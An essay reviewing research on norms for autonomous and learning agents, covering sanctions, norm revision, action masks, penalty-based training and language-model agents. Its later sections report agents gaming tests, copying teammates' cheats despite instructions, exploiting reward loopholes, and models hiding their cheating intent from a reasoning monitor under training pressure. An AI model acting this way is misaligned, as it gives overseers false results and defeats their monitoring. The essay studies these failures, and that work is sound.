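Following even a well-revised norm will sometimes be wrong. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, argue that a responsible agent must normally respect norms but depart from them when blind obedience would make things worse. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and on court cases to explain what would make such a departure legitimate.

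If a self-driving car crosses to the wrong side of the road and explains that it was avoiding a collision, Singh and Singh would ask whether a collision was really imminent, whether the car believed it was, and whether it was wise, in that traffic, to risk several head-on crashes to avoid a minor one. They don't think every deviation is justified. They cite Tesla's "assertive" driving mode, which let cars roll through stop signs, as a sign that companies may design agents to skirt the law.

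Of the critics discussed here, Singh and Singh engage most directly with Dastani's work. They cite three papers he co-wrote and credit the 2020 paper on sanctions with identifying the need to change norms at run time. They disagree with Dastani about the role of sanctions. They think the legitimacy of a decision should determine the sanction, and that a sanction cannot make a decision legitimate or illegitimate.

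Sanctions leave room for justified violations, but under a fixed fine, who violates a norm depends on what they will pay, not on how good their reasons are. On the simulated ring road, the drivers who kept speeding as fines rose had the largest budgets, and a driver with an emergency but no money would have obeyed the limit.

Revising the norm helps only if good reasons for breaking it are common and recorded in the data. If many ambulances break a speed limit, and the traces record which vehicles are ambulances, the program can learn an exception for them. But one driver's justified violation among 1,500 journeys changes the accuracy score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so revision is unlikely to help that driver. Somebody would have to hear the case and cancel the fine, and neither method includes a procedure for that.

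A more sweeping attack on rules appeared in an abstract, possibly written by one of the convenors, for a 2024 conference panel convened by Garnett, Stoneham and colleagues of the University of York. Its main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by treating a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. The author argues that no rule can foresee every such moment, and that disobedience can also have value as protest or self-expression. The author says regulations are always "too late, too local and too hard to enforce", and calls the belief that rules will solve social and technical problems "regulo-solutionism".

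The abstract is about AI safety policy in general and does not discuss Dastani's work. It criticises the plan to build rules into autonomous systems as "guardrails", which is closer to blocking violations than to imposing sanctions for them. An officer who faces punishment can still disobey, whereas a system that launches automatically cannot. The Petrov case is therefore a good argument against blocking when the people who wrote the rule may have been wrong. It is a weaker argument for letting machines choose when to disobey, because it is a single case in which the person who disobeyed was right. The abstract offers no test for distinguishing a machine with Petrov's judgement from one that is mistaken.

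### Norms without institutions

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, objects to treating a written text as the source of norms. She argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that human groups hold together because their members coordinate on shared judgements about what is acceptable. Those judgements come from institutions, which for her include courts, legislatures and ordinary arguments about who left the milk out in the office kitchen. A constitution uses broad phrases such as "due process" so that it can last, and it makes little sense without people with the authority to settle what those phrases mean.

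She explicitly criticizes two forms of learning-based value alignment: training a model on people's choices between answers, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. She would rather build AI with "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out its rules. Her laboratory is studying whether AI agents that join a group work out its rules better if they pay special attention to what the others punish. She presents this as an open question.

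Her argument applies only partly to Dastani's approach. A monitor with public sanctions is already a simple institution, and it produces the kind of evidence that her newcomers would look for. The norms in the traffic experiments also need little interpretation, since a car either exceeds 70 km/h or it doesn't. Her objection is stronger against a norm like the university's feedback rule, where people can disagree about what complies. The two revision methods can change a norm or its fine but cannot settle a dispute about what the norm means.

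Hadfield also argues that successful institutions balance adaptability with stability, because people need to know today what will be acceptable tomorrow. Automatic revision could upset that balance. In the hardest simulated ring-road experiment, naive synergy needed 218 revisions from its worst starting point. Real drivers would have trouble planning a journey under so many changes, and the village would be testing bad settings on them during the search. An operator could run the search in a simulator first and publish only the result, if the simulated drivers resembled the real ones closely enough.

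### What the data cannot supply

Both methods leave people to decide what the system is for. In the 2020 experiments, the researchers set the required chance of meeting the objectives anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent, to make some searches harder than others. A real road authority would have to defend such a number. In the 2022 experiments, the program treated the labels as correct, so any mistake or bias in them would pass into the revised norm. Noise and crashes did not affect the labels, but the choice of threshold did. If the time limit in the motorway example were 700 seconds instead of 450, the journey at 60 km/h would be labelled good, and the revised norm would be right about all four journeys.

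Labelling is harder when an outcome depends on many agents. Nobody can say which of a thousand drivers caused a traffic jam. One option is to mark every journey during the jam as bad, but that gives careful drivers the same label as reckless ones. The 2022 paper mentions this option and leaves it for future work.

The revised norm is also limited to facts that somebody chose to record. On the motorway these were position, speed, vehicle type and distance to the vehicle ahead. If accidents happened mainly in fog, the program could not produce a norm about fog. It might lower the speed limit in all weather, or find no useful change.

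A program that revises norms from data also cannot learn to forbid a new kind of harm until some of the traces contain it. That delay is tolerable when the harm is a slow journey, but not when it is nuclear war. Simulation can supply examples of harm without real victims, but only of harms that the simulator can represent. The program could respond to exhaust emissions because SUMO's developers had already modelled them.

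## Norms for agents that learn, 2023 to 2026

The simulated drivers on the ring road had fixed preferences, but a learning agent develops its behaviour from the rewards it receives, so norms have to apply during training as well as afterwards. In the December 2024 interview with ict-research.nl, Dastani says he is developing a framework that combines machine learning with deliberative reasoning, for systems that work among people and other intelligent systems. He gives the example of a coffee cup, which people immediately recognise as probably fragile and needing careful handling. Connecting perception and reasoning in this way is still a major challenge for machines. Norms depend on the same connection, because a robot can't follow a rule about fragile objects unless it can tell which objects are fragile.

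### Written norms and learned values

Developers of language models rely heavily on learning-based value alignment, which stores the standard for a model's behavior in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An explicit norm is instead stored as text or a formula in a separate component. Constitutional AI starts from principles that people can read, but after training the weights determine what the model does.

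When norms are written as formulas, anyone who knows the notation can check them and see which takes priority. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) argues that learning by trial and error gives no such assurance, because nobody can say for certain what the system has learned or which norm it will favour in a conflict. Researchers can test a trained model and probe its internals, but the results are only evidence of the standard it follows.

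Changing a learned standard means more training, which can have side effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an Anthropic experiment in which language models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated ways (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Editing a formula changes only that formula, although an agent trained under the old one may need retraining to perform well under the new one.

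Learning has the advantage in cases nobody foresaw, because a trained model generalises from its examples, though not always correctly, while a written norm applies only where its literal terms do. Alcaraz notes that people often have to write norms by hand, and that finding all the exceptions is even harder. Exceptions also allow what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms much as it might game a reward. For example, a care robot that may postpone a reminder while its user is busy could learn to keep the user busy.

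### A formula for every action

Developers can combine the two approaches by letting an agent learn freely within written limits. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, a 2024 paper by Varricchione, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, gives each action a formula about the history so far, and the agent may take the action only while its formula is true. The formulas use a temporal logic with two basic operators, "in the previous step" and "since", from which one can build others such as "at some point in the past". Because the formulas never refer to the future, a program can evaluate them without predicting anything.

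One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water leaves at up to 1 litre per second and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The two formulas amount to this:

- **Open:** the level is at most 93 litres and, if the valve is closed now, it was also closed one and two seconds ago.
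- **Close:** the level is at least 4 litres and, if the valve is open now, it was also open one and two seconds ago.

Choosing "open" when the valve is already open leaves it open. In the following run, which uses invented levels, the valve has been closed for a long time:

| Second | Level | Valve now | One second ago | Two seconds ago | Open allowed? | Close allowed? | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
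| 1 | 50 | closed | closed | closed | yes | yes | open |
| 2 | 51 | open | closed | closed | yes | no | open |
| 3 | 52 | open | open | closed | yes | no | open |
| 4 | 53 | open | open | open | yes | yes | close |

In seconds 2 and 3, the agent cannot close the valve, however much reward that would bring. The mask uses only the current facts and the truth values of the formulas' parts one step earlier, so the memory it needs does not grow as the run gets longer.

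The designer has to choose the numbers. The limit of 93 works because three seconds of inflow add at most 6 litres, which takes the level to 99. But if the same run starts at 92 litres, the level reaches 94 in second 3. "Open" is then forbidden because the level is above 93, and "close" is forbidden because the valve has been open for only two seconds. If those are the only choices, the agent has no permitted action. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always allowed, so whoever writes the formulas has to ensure this, perhaps by adding an action that leaves the valve alone.

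They prove two theorems. The first is that an agent trained with a mask can learn any optimal policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that satisfies the constraints. The proof adds the truth values of the formulas' parts to the description of the situation from which the agent learns. The permitted actions then depend only on the current description, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The number of added features grows in proportion to the length of the formulas, but the number of possible situations can grow exponentially. The learner also needs access to these truth values, even though the norm is outside it.

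The second theorem compares masks with shields, an older kind of filter. A program generates a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, which can take time doubly exponential in the length of the rule. Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every shield there is a mask that, given the same information, restricts actions in exactly the same way. Masks are therefore at least as expressive and take much less computation to run, but a shield's designer can require that the tank never overflow and have the program compute when opening the valve is safe.

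They tested masks in two small simulated worlds, each a grid of 25 cells. In one, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four party guests. It must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone a second drink or snack, but it cannot recognise children or remember whom it has served. The mask has this information. The comparison robot had a restraining bolt, which gives extra reward for satisfying the rules. It broke them a median of 164.5 times over ten training runs. The masked robot could not break them, and it also learned to complete all four deliveries sooner, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

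In the other world, a boat should sail clockwise round a track, but a loophole lets it earn reward by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. An ordinary learning agent found the loophole and scored 0 out of a possible 100 for progress round the track. With a mask that allowed each direction of movement only after the right checkpoints, the agent learned the optimal route. The designers already knew about this loophole, so the result doesn't show that masks protect against unknown ones.

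A mask is a form of regimentation, so unlike sanctions, it does not leave the agent free to violate a norm. If a guest spills a drink, the robot cannot bring another unless the designer wrote an exception. This work therefore supports Dastani's claims about explicit and external norms, but not his claim about sanctions.

### Punishing violations during training

Restraining bolts leave agents able to violate norms, but the original version rewards them for complying, which they can exploit. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by researchers at TU Wien, illustrates this with the rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In standard logic, a car satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so an agent can collect rewards by dawdling on an empty road. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents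 via Restraining Bolts*, replaced these rewards with penalties for violations.

Designers still had to set the size of each penalty by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, which won the 2025 award, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking. They prove that an agent that learns the optimal policy under these penalties violates the top norm as little as possible, then the second norm as little as possible given the first, and so on.

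Their test agent is a merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. One norm requires the merchant to reach the market before sunset, and a lower-ranked one forbids entering dangerous areas. The only route to the market passes through a dangerous area. With the prohibition alone, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. With both norms, the merchant crosses that area but avoids a second one, although going through it would bring more resources. The computed punishments were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The higher-ranked norm needed a smaller punishment, presumably because the merchant also earns rewards at the market.

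The method can also handle duties that arise after a violation, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a merchant who breaks a norm by entering a dangerous area and then meets bandits must hand over the goods. Failing to do so has its own punishment, so the merchant still has a reason to behave well after the first violation. Designers can switch off a norm without retraining the agent, because it learns a separate estimate of future violations for each norm.

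These punishments resemble sanctions, but they leave less freedom than a €10 fine. The algorithm makes them large enough that extra profit never justifies a violation, so an optimal merchant breaks a norm only to follow a higher-ranked one or because it has no way to comply. Computing the punishments for the two conflicting norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

A strict ranking of norms can also have absurd results. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out that a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. They allow a small loss on a high-ranked norm for a large gain on a lower one, and search for suitable punishments by trying many combinations.

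Neufeld and colleagues trained neural networks to play the arcade game *Pac-Man* under various norms. Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. When eating ghosts was forbidden, they ate fewer than 0.01, although the average score of one type of agent fell from 1,490 to 869. The researchers then added a conflicting, higher-ranked duty to eat one ghost early in the game. Agents trained with one learning algorithm missed the deadline in 4 per cent of games and ate 1.03 ghosts on average, while those trained with another missed it in 41 per cent. When a further norm required agents to give up a turn after eating a ghost, those trained with the second algorithm always did so.

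The search used 100 trials for each set of norms and trained five agents per trial. The longest training runs took about five hours each, so 500 runs of that length would take about 2,500 hours on one processor core. The earlier method let people switch norms off without retraining, but this version returns to a single combined reward and loses that ability. That weakens the claim that people can easily change a norm when it fails.

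In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) separate the norm from the reward. The reward represents the agent's mission, and a formula in deontic logic specifies what the agent ought to bring about, such as a probability of at least 0.85 of reaching its goal without entering a hazard. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. For each situation in turn, it considers only actions that keep the probability high enough and switches to a new action if that increases the reward.

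The final policy satisfies the norm, but Makarova and Abbas prove only that no single switch can improve it. A better policy may require several switches at once. In a test with six states, the basic algorithm got stuck on a worse policy. Adding random exploration helped, but even with the best setting, only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

They say they are not yet concerned with conflicts between norms. Their test formulas also provide no duties for runs that go wrong, which may be up to 15 per cent of runs in the hazard example. Masks do not rank norms either, so the designer must resolve conflicts when writing the formulas. A mask can, however, impose a duty after a violation it could not prevent, because its formulas can refer to the past. If a guest passes a beer to a child, for instance, the mask could block every action except calling a parent.

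### Who supplies the labels

A mask that forbids serving alcohol to children works only if the system can identify who is a child. In the party simulation, the program supplied that fact. A real robot would have to infer it from a camera image, and the guarantee would cover only guests whom the robot had classified correctly. Researchers call the component that turns raw observations into such facts a labelling function, and they usually assume that it is already available. Neufeld and colleagues do so in the *Pac-Man* work and suggest that object detection could provide the labels. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, another paper Dastani co-wrote, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) extend the kinds of history that a reward can depend on, such as whether a robot retraced its own path out of a maze. They also take the labels as given.

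Part of the problem is deciding which labels a norm needs. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a five-stage process for this:

1. Developers list what the agent can sense and do.
2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others turn broad principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and gaps.
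4. Developers build the rules into the agent.
5. They verify that it complies before anyone deploys it.

In the care robot example, "respect autonomy" becomes a check on whether a person who has fallen agrees to a call for help. If the person refuses, the robot must not call for several minutes. Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The software detects that these rules conflict if a fire starts just after someone has refused help, and the designers can then shorten the ban on calling. It can also report that the rules fail to prevent a harm, but only if somebody has listed that harm as a concern. The process exposes missing labels early, because every term in a rule must correspond to something the agent can detect. It does not make detection accurate, so a robot that mistakes exercise for a fall will still offer to call an ambulance, even though it is following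 its rules.

An agent can also learn the labels. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on puzzles, including Sudoku boards made of images of handwritten digits. Nobody tells the system which digit is in which cell. It learns only whether a move led to a violation, and a logical circuit rules out impossible descriptions, such as a cell that contains both a 1 and a 2. The system then picks the most likely description of the board and masks the moves that would break the rules. The table shows the share of games with at least one violation, as recorded at the end of training:

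| Puzzle | No mask (PPO) | Learned soft mask (PLPG) | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5×5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Image Sudoku, 2×2 | 60.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Image Sudoku, 5×5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

These are large improvements, but the rates are not zero. With learned labels, a mask blocks only the moves that the system classifies as violations, and the system makes more mistakes early in training. It also learns partly from moves that break the rules, which does no harm in Sudoku but could in a chemical plant. A person or an automatic detector still has to recognise those violations. Han and colleagues leave both formulas about the past and incorrect constraints to future work.

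### Language-model agents that copy a cheat

None of these experiments used language-model agents, which write text and code and call software tools. Some norms would transfer easily. The software that runs a coding agent has access to each tool call, so a mask could block edits to the test files and allow "submit" only if the agent has run the tests since it last changed the code. A rule against writing code that merely recognises the test inputs is harder to enforce, because writing code is permitted and the violation depends on what the code contains.

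Vaid (2026) studied agents under this kind of rule in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing special code for the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the first experiments, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

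In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so detection was not the main obstacle here. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. Rejection helped, since the rate was far higher after an accepted cheat, but the result is still poor given how few cheats the reviewer missed.

Rejection differs from a calibrated sanction because it removes the gain from cheating without adding a penalty. Suppose an accepted submission is worth 100 points and an honest failure is worth 0. If the reviewer approves 1 cheat in 172, cheating earns 0.6 points on average, which is still more than an honest failure earns. A 1-point penalty for each rejected cheat would make the average negative. In most of the experiments the incentives were worse, because an automatic check rejected honest code for failing the faulty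 test and accepted cheats for passing it.

The calculation assumes that agents care about points, but Vaid's agents had none to lose. They may have copied the cheat simply because the record contained the working code, whether it was labelled "accepted" or "rejected". If so, a fine would not stop agents from learning the cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

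The closest thing to a sanction in the study was a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate "was penalized". It cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, but the line combined a reversal with a penalty of unstated size, so the effect of the penalty alone is unknown. Warnings worked better if they came early enough. When the cheat had no label, cheating fell from 54 to 18 of 84 agents after an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in a chat message. In another experiment, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

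The models also differed greatly under the same written rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain this. If so, whether an agent follows a norm that exists only in its instructions depends on its learned values, which explicit norms were supposed to make less important.

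Stronger penalties, if applied through training, can also reward agents for evading detection. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to check models' reasoning for signs of cheating and made its verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention to do so in their reasoning. An operator can keep the monitor's findings out of training, but then a sanction can influence the agent only through what the agent reads while it works, as the audit line did.
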